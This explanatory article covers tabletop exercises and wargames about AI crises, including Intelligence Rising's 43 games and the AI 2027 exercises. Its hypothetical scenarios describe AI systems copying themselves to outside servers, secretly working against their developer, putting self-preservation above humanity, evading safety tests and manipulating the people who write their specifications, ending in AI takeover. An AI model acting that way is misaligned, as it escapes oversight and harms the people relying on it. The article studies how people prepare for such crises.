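# Tabletop exercises and wargames for AI crisis decisions

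## What is a tabletop exercise, and why rehearse an AI crisis?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds, without moving any real staff or equipment. In a wargame, opposing players make choices that change what happens next; despite the name, it need not be about war. Emergency planners use these exercises to prepare for disasters such as floods and epidemics. Researchers have also used them for crises caused by AI systems since at least 2018, and governments and AI companies now run them too. In some exercises, an AI system suddenly becomes far more capable. In others, players face a loss of control, where the system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

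Some organisers run these exercises to prepare participants, some to find gaps in a plan, and some to learn what real leaders would do. An exercise can do well at one of these and badly at the others, so any evaluation has to start with what the exercise was for.

### The main forms

Much of the vocabulary comes from emergency management. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides exercises into discussion-based ones, where people talk through what they would do, and operations-based ones, where they do at least some of it.

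Tabletop exercises are discussion-based. In a basic one, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, players receive prewritten messages, called injects, that change the situation. Games are also discussion-based. They often involve two or more competing teams, and a script or a ruling on the spot may determine the consequences of a move. RAND Europe, the European arm of the US research organisation RAND, defines a game as having several independent decision-makers, a set of rules, and a situation that changes as the players interact.

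Among operations-based exercises, a drill practises one function in one organisation, such as an evacuation. In a functional exercise, managers run the response in real time but usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies send out staff and equipment as they would in a real emergency.

Practitioners use terms such as "tabletop exercise" and "strategic simulation game" loosely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) uses both for Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology firms racing to build advanced AI. Exercises are more usefully distinguished by whether players' choices can change what happens to them, and by whether anyone carries out those choices in the real world. Nobody does in Intelligence Rising, so players can decide to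 switch off a data centre but do not find out whether the switch works.

### How a turn runs

In an invented example, six people sit round a table, playing the head of an AI company, the company's security chief, a prime minister, an interior minister, an energy minister and the head of the national cyber agency. The facilitator, who runs the session, reads out the scenario. On Saturday morning, the company discovers that an experimental coding agent copied itself overnight to rented servers at a cloud provider, and nobody knows why.

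After ten minutes of questions, the facilitator hands over an inject, a one-page message from the provider. The same account has now opened servers in two other countries, and the provider will cut it off only on a written government order, because a hospital group uses the same hardware. The energy minister wants everything shut off immediately. The company head asks for two hours to study the copies. The interior minister asks whether any law allows the government to give such an order. Nobody at the table knows, but the prime minister orders the shutdown anyway.

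Someone then has to determine the result of that decision, using rules, dice or the facilitator's judgement. This step is called adjudication. In this game, the rules give the order a one-in-three chance of reaching the foreign servers in time. The facilitator rolls a die, the order fails, and the next turn begins with one copy still running.

After the last turn, the players stop playing their roles and review what they did. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran early political games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the US Army War College that practically everyone involved thought this review was perhaps the most valuable part. Bloomfield (1959) added in *Political Gaming* that it works poorly straight after play because people need time to get out of a role. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider the review essential to research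 in particular because players use it to explain their choices. The organisers then write an after-action report, which describes what happened and what should change.

### From Prussian staff games to the Day After

The elements of that example are about two centuries old. In 1811 Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian official, devised a battle game on a sand table. Players sent their orders to an umpire, who told each side only what it would have known in the field. In 1824 his son moved the game to a map, coloured the two sides red and blue, and wrote rules for calculating the result of each engagement (Vego, 2012, *German War Gaming*). When Karl von Müffling, chief of the Prussian general staff, saw it, he exclaimed, "It's not a game at all! It's training for war." A royal decree then directed every regiment to play it.

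*Europe's Earliest Kriegsspiel?* (Wintjes, 2015) traces the 1824 rules to weapons performance data gathered between 1800 and 1812. Designers kept rewriting the rules as the Prussian infantry went through seven rifles, and at least 16 sets had appeared by the end of the century. Officers could therefore learn from the game how a new weapon would affect their tactics. But the detailed rules made play tedious, and in 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping them and letting an experienced umpire decide the results. His "free" game was quicker and more popular with officers, but the quality of its results depended on the umpire's judgement.

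RAND applied the free style to politics. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) described a procedure that RAND's social scientists had developed over the previous five years, in which people played governments rather than armies. According to Bloomfield, RAND's experimenters soon stopped assigning numbers to political and economic factors because this oversimplified the world they wanted to study. One team of umpires ruled on whether each written move was plausible. A second team, called "nature", introduced new crises when play slowed, much as a facilitator now uses injects. At MIT's own game in 1958, ten teams of senior scholars and officials spent three days playing out an imagined coup in Poland.

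The format closest to today's AI exercises dates from the early 1990s, when RAND studied the spread of nuclear weapons for the US Air Force. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, had groups of 6 to 12 people act as advisers to the president. Each group began on "The Day Of" a critical change in the nuclear situation, moved to "The Day After" somebody used a nuclear weapon, then went back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, to ask what policy could have made the crisis less likely or less damaging. At every step the group wrote the president a decision memo. Across four scenarios, 239 people took part at least once.

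The researchers considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the new nuclear power, but decided against it because separate games might have run too differently for the groups' choices to be compared. Running them would also have distracted the staff from observing. The Day After format thus gives up an opponent who responds, which is much of what defines a wargame, so that many people can work on the same problem. RAND has since reused the format for AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on two-hour sessions in which participants play the US president's senior security advisers.

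Emergency managers made exercises a routine part of administration. Under the US doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), an organisation runs increasingly complex exercises over several years, each building on the one before. An improvement plan accompanies the after-action report and sets out the corrections to make. At a tabletop exercise, organisers should remind players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment".

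### Teaching, testing and finding out what people do

The Saturday-morning game could serve any of three purposes. It could teach the person playing the interior minister that the government's legal powers are unclear. It could test a plan by exposing a fault that someone can fix, such as a shutdown order with no legal basis. Or a researcher could treat the fictional prime minister's decision as evidence of what a real one would do.

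Writers on gaming divide its purposes in slightly different ways. Goldhamer and Speier listed education, trying out a strategy before using it in reality, and finding problems for further research. Panda and Reddie separate games that educate from games that answer a question. Intelligence Rising fits partly in both categories because its stated aims are to explore possible AI futures and to raise awareness of the catastrophic risks.

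Of the uses of these games, teaching has the best record, at least by reputation. Bloomfield reported wide agreement that the clearest successes of political gaming were educational, and that players and instructors were very enthusiastic about the games. Enthusiasm is weak evidence of learning, and so is later testimony from veterans, such as the Prussian general, quoted by Vego, who credited war games for his officers' quick decisions in 1870–71. Still, a game can teach without a likely scenario or accurate play. Bloomfield once cast a strongly anti-American foreign student as the US Secretary of State, and the student came out chastened, with a grudging admiration for the man who held the job. The game succeeded as teaching, even though the student's play was no evidence of how a real Secretary of State behaves.

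Testing a plan requires having one, and the participants should be the people who would carry it out. A fault found in the exercise is usually real, however far-fetched the scenario, but a smooth run may only mean that the organisers asked easy questions. A game can test only the parts of a plan that its designer includes. From 1897, for example, Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff, used games to rehearse an invasion of France through Belgium, and they routinely ended with the French army encircled. According to Vego, none of the games covered the political and economic consequences of marching through a neutral country. Some historians think Schlieffen did see the problem but misjudged the British.

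Learning how people would behave is the hardest of the three. The players have to resemble real decision-makers and face realistic pressures, and one session is only one case. Bloomfield, an enthusiast for gaming, called the idea of predicting the future with it the "ultimate temerity". He doubted that Americans could react as people from very different cultures would, and he thought human contrariness would defeat any elaborate forecast. He did report some striking successes, such as the MIT students who in 1958 anticipated the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, a move the umpires had thought implausible. But such successes are weak evidence without a count of the failures. Bloomfield liked the idea of running the same game several times in parallel, and of giving the same problem to an ordinary planning group and to "one mad genius in a closet", to compare the answers.

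Millot and colleagues deliberately picked participants from across the Washington policy community, and they claimed no statistical relevance for the results. They claimed only to have uncovered the community's main schools of thought. That is a modest and believable use of an exercise, which can show the range of options that informed people will argue for, but not how often real leaders would choose each one.

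These aims also call for different designs. A no-fault setting helps people admit that they do not know the law, which is useful for teaching and for finding faults. But it also removes the fear of blame, which may strongly influence a real minister's decisions. An opponent who responds to the players' moves makes a game vivid but makes its runs hard to compare. Saying that an exercise "worked" therefore means little unless the organiser specifies which of the three aims it met.

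### The case for rehearsing an AI crisis, and the doubt

Smith and colleagues make the fullest argument for exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that on some definitions could match people at every intellectual task. They reason that AGI's effects could be very large but that nobody can predict them in detail. Governments will therefore struggle to write the right policy in advance and are more likely to make it in response to particular incidents. They can still prepare contingency plans before an incident, and games suit this work because players can explore a problem before anyone knows which factors matter or how they are related.

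Other features of such a crisis favour rehearsal. Few people would make the main decisions. The committee that RAND simulates fits round one table, so an exercise can reach a large share of them, though some may have left office before the crisis. They might have days, or less, to act. The plans are also thin. Participants in RAND's sessions said that the United States had neither thought through a response to the attack they faced nor built the capabilities for one. Planners for ordinary emergencies can use records of past floods and fires. Panda and Reddie note that nuclear strategists have had no nuclear war between states to study, and gaming has long helped to fill that gap. Planners for a large-scale loss of control over AI face much the same difficulty.

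The same lack of precedent is the best reason to doubt these exercises. Smith and colleagues concede that it is unclear how a loss of control might manifest, yet someone running an exercise has to decide what the AI system's goals are, how fast it spreads, and whether cutting the power stops it. The Prussian designers had firing data for their tables, but the one-in-three chance in the Saturday-morning game was the designer's guess. A player could wrongly take it as evidence that shutdown orders usually fail. Bloomfield worried about Americans playing foreign governments. Playing an escaped AI system is harder, because the player can't consult anyone who has held that role.

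This doubt most weakens claims about which countermeasure would work, since the scenario's author has supplied the answer. It also weakens claims about what leaders would choose, because their choices depend on facts the author made up, which adds to the older problems with role-play. It matters much less when an exercise is used to find gaps in authority and communication. If no minister knows who may order a cloud provider to cut off a customer, that gap exists whether the emergency is a runaway agent, a foreign attack or a software fault.

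Rehearsal could also do harm. People who have practised one imagined AI crisis may apply its solution to a different one, as Schlieffen's officers might have expected every march through Belgium to end in encirclement. Varying the scenario reduces this danger, and is easy to do when sessions last two hours and require no preparation. It cannot remove the danger, because the people who write the scenarios have not seen the real crisis.

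## What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising?

In Intelligence Rising, teams playing governments and technology firms race to build radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The game covers roughly a decade of fictional time and has no prewritten crisis, so any emergency results from the teams' own moves. Three of the designers have published what they learned from running 43 sessions, and they report that no team ever delayed deploying such a system because of imminent safety concerns. Readers need to know how the game works to judge whether the players or the rules produced that result.

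### The rules

The game began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), improvised an AI future with two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The session "did not end well", according to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events that the project held over the next two years, with between 3 and 70 participants. Players picked their own roles and did whatever they could think of. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world, and the designers found it hard to see patterns across such different stories. They wrote proper rules in 2019 and revised them for online play in 2020. The 43 games all used essentially the 2020 rules.

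The four teams represent the US government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet (Google's parent) or Microsoft, and a Chinese company such as Tencent or Baidu. Each team has scores for hard power (mainly military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, as well as a stock of "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power combined.

A turn covers two fictional years and takes about half an hour. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to two policy actions and assigns its talent to research. A policy action can be anything the players can describe, from a visa scheme to a naval blockade. Each team can keep at most one of its two actions secret, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the briefing slides for players. No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the moves together.

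Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries depend on which. One lane of the 2020 tree covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Discoveries unlock products and capabilities that raise a team's scores. For example, an early language model unlocks "Automated Propaganda", which is worth one point of soft power. Some advances also bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. The fourth and highest level holds two kinds of radically transformative AI: a general intelligence that pursues goals as an agent, and a broad collection of specialised AI services.

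A team wins by building either of these safely, or by keeping one of its four scores at least three points above everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone loses if somebody develops a transformative system without enough safety work, or if global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero. The slides list no way for all the teams to win together.

Every second turn, the US team faces an election, which the facilitator decides by rolling a die after considering the state of the country. If teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator may run a defection check, asking each signatory in secret whether it will comply. Cheating is harder when the signatories have put effort into verification. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and one failure means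 a bad ending for everyone. If three teams each have an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance of a good ending is 51%.

### One turn, worked through

In an invented fourth turn, global stability is 4 and a US election is due. Alphabet publicly promises to share its safety research with other American labs and secretly assigns three units of talent to a more autonomous kind of AI agent. The US government uses one action on a law against AI-made disinformation and the other on winning the election. The Chinese government announces university scholarships and secretly commits three points of cyber power to hacking Alphabet. Tencent recruits researchers and assigns its talent to safety.

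The facilitator now rolls six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. Suppose each unit committed earns one die and a single success is enough. Three dice then have about a 70% chance of succeeding, or 1 − (2/3)³. In this turn, both Alphabet's research and the Chinese break-in succeed. The facilitator describes Alphabet launching its new agents, which earn it a point of budget and put many office workers out of a job. Stability drops to 3, and the president loses the election. The facilitator then privately tells the Chinese players that they have a copy of Alphabet's research.

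As the fifth turn begins, Alphabet's players wrongly think they are well ahead. The new president is not committed to any understanding the old one reached with Beijing. Every team made a defensible choice for its role, but the world is now less stable and closer to a race, and only one team knows that the competitors are even.

### Who played, and who remembered

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed the 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours of play. Five were held at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38: seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, four AI companies, two insurers, and various training courses, student societies and academic groups. Most of these sessions had 8 to 12 players. Of all 43 games, 21 were in the United Kingdom, 7 were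 in the United States and 8 were fully online. None of the in-person games was in China, and the list of clients has no category for governments.

The players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran all the games. They also helped design the game, and they wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with a narrative of events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. The facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

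To prepare the study, Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then independently listed what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines recurred, and how running the game had changed their views. Saeri led a session in which the three facilitators grouped these notes and agreed on labels.

The results are therefore the shared recollections of three facilitators, with no completed form for 26 of the games. The paper seldom gives counts, and phrases such as "most games", "quite a few games" and "a large minority" can't be turned into reliable rates. The facilitators probably also remember sessions with dramatic endings better than others. They had exchanged lessons throughout the period, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three strangers would be. The paper acknowledges most of these problems.

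### What kept happening

Theft was among the most common events. Teams stole model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or research secrets, and the victims often found out only near the end that they had lost their lead. One bloc surprisingly often led in research while the other led in cyber power, which made a successful theft especially disruptive. Players also routinely deceived each other. For example, a company might sign a treaty against advancing AI capabilities but keep advancing them in secret.

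When all research was public, companies almost always ended up racing each other. Company teams spent much of their time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, then left their own safety research until very late or tried to get somebody else to pay for it. In most games, states joined the race by backing a company. In a large minority, states competed directly, which often required nationalising companies.

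Government teams mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or nearing radically transformative AI. Global stability might fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Sometimes a government took strong action on safety early and then moved on to other goals. US elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican usually disrupted trust and agreements with other states, though the facilitators noticed that even American players were not good at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties.

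Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly, and in those that did, defections were common. Players tended to negotiate in the closing turns, when they had little time to draft a sound agreement. Results were best when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and signed treaties with strong verification.

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In one example, China and Tencent launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet. Some conflicts spread to conventional forces, and players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its main chip factories, which slowed Western AI work without stopping it.

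The facilitators' explanation for the attacks is that a losing state without a treaty protecting its independence may see a rival's success as a threat to its existence and feel justified in taking enormous risks to prevent it. The facilitators came to regard agreements protecting both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. They also became more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that such an agreement protected Western states. Their argument is serious even without the games as evidence. The games show that players find it natural to act on this reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a record of states doing so.

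### Why did no team wait?

In almost all games, the facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay deployment. Many players knew the case for caution well, and some had made it at length while playing their roles. Still, no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

Some groups did pause for safety checks before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree, but none stopped once they had reached it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the early pauses frequently led to better outcomes, though they consider them "perhaps less realistic". They do not say how many groups paused. If real decision-makers behave the same way, a plan that relies on a company stopping itself at the last step is a poor one, and any commitment to stop should take effect earlier.

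The number of games limits how much can be concluded from seeing no delays. Suppose each game offered one independent chance to delay, and a team took it with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no delay in *n* games is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 40 games the limit is 7.5%, or 7.2% by the exact formula. On these assumptions, seeing no delays would not be surprising even if they happened in up to about one game in 14.

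But the games were not independent. The same three people ran them under nearly the same rules, for players from overlapping circles. If games with the same facilitator resemble each other with correlation *ρ*, then 40 games divided equally among three facilitators contain about as much information as 40 / (1 + 12.3*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 40 games would be equivalent to 11 or 12 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 23%. Nobody can estimate the correlation from these results, because every game had the same outcome. The figure of 40 is a guess, because some games ended before anyone had a system to deploy. A single forgotten delay would raise the limit from 7% to about 11%, even if the games were fully independent.

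A larger problem is that the rules reward deployment. Suppose a team's system has a 60% chance of passing the safety roll. Another turn of research would raise this to 80%, but there is a 40% chance that a rival, also at 60%, will deploy first. If the team deploys now, it has a 60% chance of winning. If it waits, it wins only if the rival doesn't deploy first (60%) and its own system then passes the roll (80%). That gives it a 48% chance, so a player who cares only about winning should deploy now.

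Suppose the player also values a rival's safe success, at a fraction *v* of a win. Waiting is then worth 0.48 + 0.24*v*, which exceeds 0.6 once *v* is more than one half. With these invented numbers, the decision depends on how much a player minds coming second, and the goal of the game is to come first. Under its rules, a disaster and a rival's victory both count as failing to win, whereas a real executive would have to live with the disaster's consequences or could be killed by it. Waiting is even less attractive on the last turn, because the team may not get another chance to deploy.

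The finding does not show that real companies face incentives as simple as the game's. Courts, insurers, journalists and a company's own staff might all make it wait, and in this game they exist only in the facilitator's narration. But real companies also lose if a rival gets there first, so the game may reproduce their incentives. If it does, the finding means that informed people who accept those incentives will gamble, which is worth knowing.

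The choice of players could bias the result in either direction. People who worry about AI risk should be more willing than most to delay, which makes the zero more impressive. But players are also supposed to act as they believe a company would, and people who worry about AI risk often believe that companies will race. A player who would personally wait might therefore deploy for the sake of realism. The study cannot separate these effects because it does not record the reasons teams gave for deploying.

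### How much the rules explain

Axios overstated what the games show when it wrote in March 2025, in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. The designers were already concerned about such competition and built a game in which it could happen. They concede that they have pushed its narratives in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly".

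There is some evidence that players raced even before the game had its present victory conditions. The 2019 rules had a technology tree and a score for "world chaos", but the designers had not yet formalised what counted as winning. Avin and colleagues observed that in almost all games players kept pursuing more advanced technology with every resource they could spare, including when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. The promise of victory therefore cannot fully explain the racing. However, Avin and colleagues had played few games under those rules, and a chart of locked technologies itself encourages players to unlock them.

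The game's design does more to explain why government policy came late. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act in advance. A government team also gets only two policy actions every two years, so over five turns it has ten for everything it does in a decade, including elections, Taiwan and the budget. Real governments have limited attention too, but their separate ministries can work on misinformation and dangerous AI at the same time. Players could still have used their few actions with more foresight, and in most games they didn't. The delay is therefore partly evidence about the players, but its size is a result of the rules.

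The built-in pace of AI progress has a similar effect. The designers made it faster than they expected real progress to be, partly for drama and partly because players can imagine the politics of the next decade more easily than those of 2050. By 2024 they had concluded, to their discomfort, that the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate. This makes the game's pace more believable, but it doesn't show that the rulings on treaties, cyberattacks or safety, which also determined how each game ended, were realistic.

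Frequent treaty defections in the game are compatible with most players keeping their word. The facilitator asks every signatory whether it wants to cheat, and one cheat is enough to count as a defection. If each of four teams independently cheats with a probability of 20%, at least one will do so in 59% of treaties. This suggests that a treaty among several parties needs verification even if nearly all of them are honest.

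Some behaviour clearly came from the players. The facilitators presented China and the Chinese company as separate teams, yet the two usually behaved as one and spent most of their turns at the same table. No rule required this, and the players were mostly European and American, so the pattern reflects what they believed about China. The facilitators reinforced part of the pattern by making a US team pass additional checks before it could nationalise a company, to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. The finding that nationalisation is easier in China therefore results partly from a decision by the facilitators, who also reported the finding.

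The apparent benefit of an early pause is the least informative of the results. Safety research improves the odds of a good outcome on the final roll, a pause leaves time for that research, and the facilitator decides how safe the system is. Under these rules, pausing will help in the game whether or not it would help in reality. Groups that agreed to pause may also have been more cooperative in other ways.

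The designers could test much of this easily. They could give half of the groups the current victory conditions and the other half a way to win together, then record whether anyone delays. They could also assign facilitators who had no part in the design and ask deploying teams to write down their reasons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for other teams to develop and run similar games so that researchers can compare the lessons.

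### Effects on players, and the newer versions

Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game, so its effect on players matters more than its value as a forecast. The facilitators report that players' beliefs can change substantially. Players came to see dramatic AI progress as a realistic prospect, became humbler about their plans, and better understood why computer security matters. They tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the early turns, and about catastrophe later. But the game's technology tree introduces lesser dangers before greater ones, so this shift does not show that anyone left with different views.

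The authors describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after games. CSER reports that the project also surveys participants before and after play, and promises a series of academic publications "shortly". In 2025 the facilitators still described the surveys and interviews as separate research to be published later, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Even if the surveys showed a clear change, a good lecture might have achieved as much in a quarter of the time. Finding out would require a comparison group and a further survey some months later.

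A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now manages Intelligence Rising. Axios reported that teams played companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek in sessions of four to five hours, or about three hours for an abbreviated version. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, which would fill a gap in the list of players. The charity has also developed Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI in scientific research. *Decision-Making at the Edge*, an entry in the SXSW London festival programme, lists a session on Science 2030 with speakers from Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

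The most relevant change to the game is the "policy tree", which the designers added in 2023 to reflect newer research on how to govern advanced AI. They left games with this feature out of the 43. They had earlier attributed weak government play to players often being unable to think of inventive regulations without advice from outside experts. If that is correct, government teams should act earlier and more effectively when the game supplies developed policies. If they still act just as late, a lack of ideas was probably not the main problem, and the next explanations to consider would be the shortage of actions or the pace of the technology. The designers could test this with records of past games, but they do not seem to have published such a comparison.

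## What do the AI 2027 exercises add?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs an exercise that begins near the point where many games of Intelligence Rising end. A company already has an AI system that speeds up its own research, and the players have months rather than a decade. Intelligence Rising uses a dice roll to decide what a system with the wrong aims would do and whether anyone would notice. This exercise can explore those questions through play because one of the players is the AI, but its organisers have to assume much more at the start.

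### How the exercise works

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the game's scenario starts in April 2027. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. China is close behind and has stolen the AI's weights. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, and the Project has run more than 30. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

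The organisers start there because they consider it the last moment in their forecast anywhere close to a robust prediction. They doubt that governments will intervene significantly before a company automates its research engineers, or that any company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and the players decide what happens.

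Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a game with a dozen people around a conference table. The players acting as the US president and chief of staff sat opposite him, and the man to his left represented the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the Project guided the session. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace the Project had forecast. Other games have had players for Europe, China and the rival AI companies.

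Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would choose its own preservation over the good of humanity if it had to. In other games, the possible aims have included good, bad and mixed ones. One was obedience to the "spec", the document in which a company sets out how its model should behave. The players used OpenAI's real spec as a reference.

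Rolling dice for the AI's aims prevents its player from choosing to make it hostile. But the organisers set the odds, and they believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. If most of the aims that can be rolled are hostile, most of the AIs will be too, whatever the other players do. Adler also points out that he is not a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task), so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be.

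### From the games to the scenario, and back

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. By September 2027, its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. The evidence for this is suggestive but inconclusive, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the safety team wants to stop using the model. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and another in which it slows down.

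The writers drafted the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the work. The AI Futures Project says the exercises forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing the subject. This is believable, because the person playing the AI has to specify which official it will persuade, and the person playing the official can refuse, whereas an essayist can just write that a cleverer AI would find some way to win.

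It is much harder to tell which parts of the plot came from players and which from the writers, because the published text seldom traces an event to a particular game. The finished scenario has also begun to influence games, since Adler's took its pace of progress from it. A later game that ends as AI 2027 does would therefore be very weak confirmation of the scenario.

### How the games ended

Most games end with someone developing superintelligence, according to the AI Futures Project. Sometimes governments barely react and cede power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war. The Project does not seem to have published a count of these outcomes. Its summary is useful as a list of possibilities but is weaker evidence than even the patchy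 records of Intelligence Rising.

A player who took part in two variants has described them in more detail. In "Plan A", the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered human extinction and American dominance equally unacceptable. The other human players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would. They didn't achieve a lasting pause, and the AIs won easily.

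The player attributes this to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can still win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China will accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that do not fear a takeover. China could not even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington. Daniel Kokotajlo, the Project's director, thought China could have played more aggressively. But the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

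The AI in "Optimal China" sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem. Once AIs were capable enough, every important person needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used each quarrel between humans to advance their own aims. The player also saw how a persuasive AI that obeyed its spec could still become dangerous by influencing the people who rewrite the spec.

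At one point in the game, missiles destroyed data centres, and Taiwan's chip factories became more important because their output was now a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. For example, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 4 a month, a month's production is 4% of the stock. If strikes destroy 60 units, the same production is 10% of what remains. A planner can use this point even if they believe nothing else in the game.

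The AIs' victory is more doubtful because it relied on persuasion, and the player was unsure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. The contrast between the two endings is also weak evidence for a pause, because each ending comes from a single game and the organisers wrote the unusually capable American government into the first. The Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which, according to Semafor's *View* (2026), proposes that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. The game can't show that a president would agree to the plan, because the president's role already included the motive for agreeing.

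Kokotajlo has also asked people in the industry whether a company would slow down. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports his account of a talk to about a hundred people, roughly 40% of them employees of leading AI companies. He asked for a show of hands on how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. People typically answered that the company would be three months ahead and would give up a third of that lead.

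That makes one month, less than a single round of the exercise. It fits the finding that nobody in Intelligence Rising delayed at the last step, and it has the advantage of coming partly from people who work at such companies. But people voting in public may follow their neighbours, and these voters were predicting a company's choice rather than making it. The lead could also be shorter. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind. A third of that lead would give it about ten days for extra safety work.

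### The same format with chickens

Other groups have adapted the exercise to their own questions. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a version that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025, over four rounds and three hours. Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of all sentient beings, first ran the original exercise to learn how it worked, then wrote a new scenario set in January 2029, in which China is exporting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens to Africa. Pairs of players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media.

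The United States banned cultivated meat in the first round, which stalled the technology there for the rest of the game. Campaigns against the chicken farms in Africa had little effect on consumers, who cared about price and availability. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and briefly succeeded. After the second round, the players learned that American companies had built AGI. This made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. A pause in AI development collapsed soon after it began, and the game ended with the United States and China close to war.

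Several players left convinced that ordinary campaigning would be too slow in such a world. One said the animal organisations had been "woefully underprepared", which may be the most useful result, because they can prepare better whether or not AGI arrives by 2029. The near-war is less informative, even though an earlier run ended the same way, because both runs inherited a format built around a race between two great powers. The organisers said they would force more of the players' actions to concern animals rather than that race next time. They also described their starting forecast as amateur and warned against treating the outcome as a prediction.

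### Does the premise decide the result?

Critics can object that the AI 2027 exercise assumes the rapid takeoff it then appears to show. In the scenario's racing ending, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, an AI better than people at all AI research in August, and superintelligence in December. A game that begins in April therefore has about eight months before superintelligence, which is three or four rounds if each covers two or three months. A finding that governments react too late is then largely a result of the timetable.

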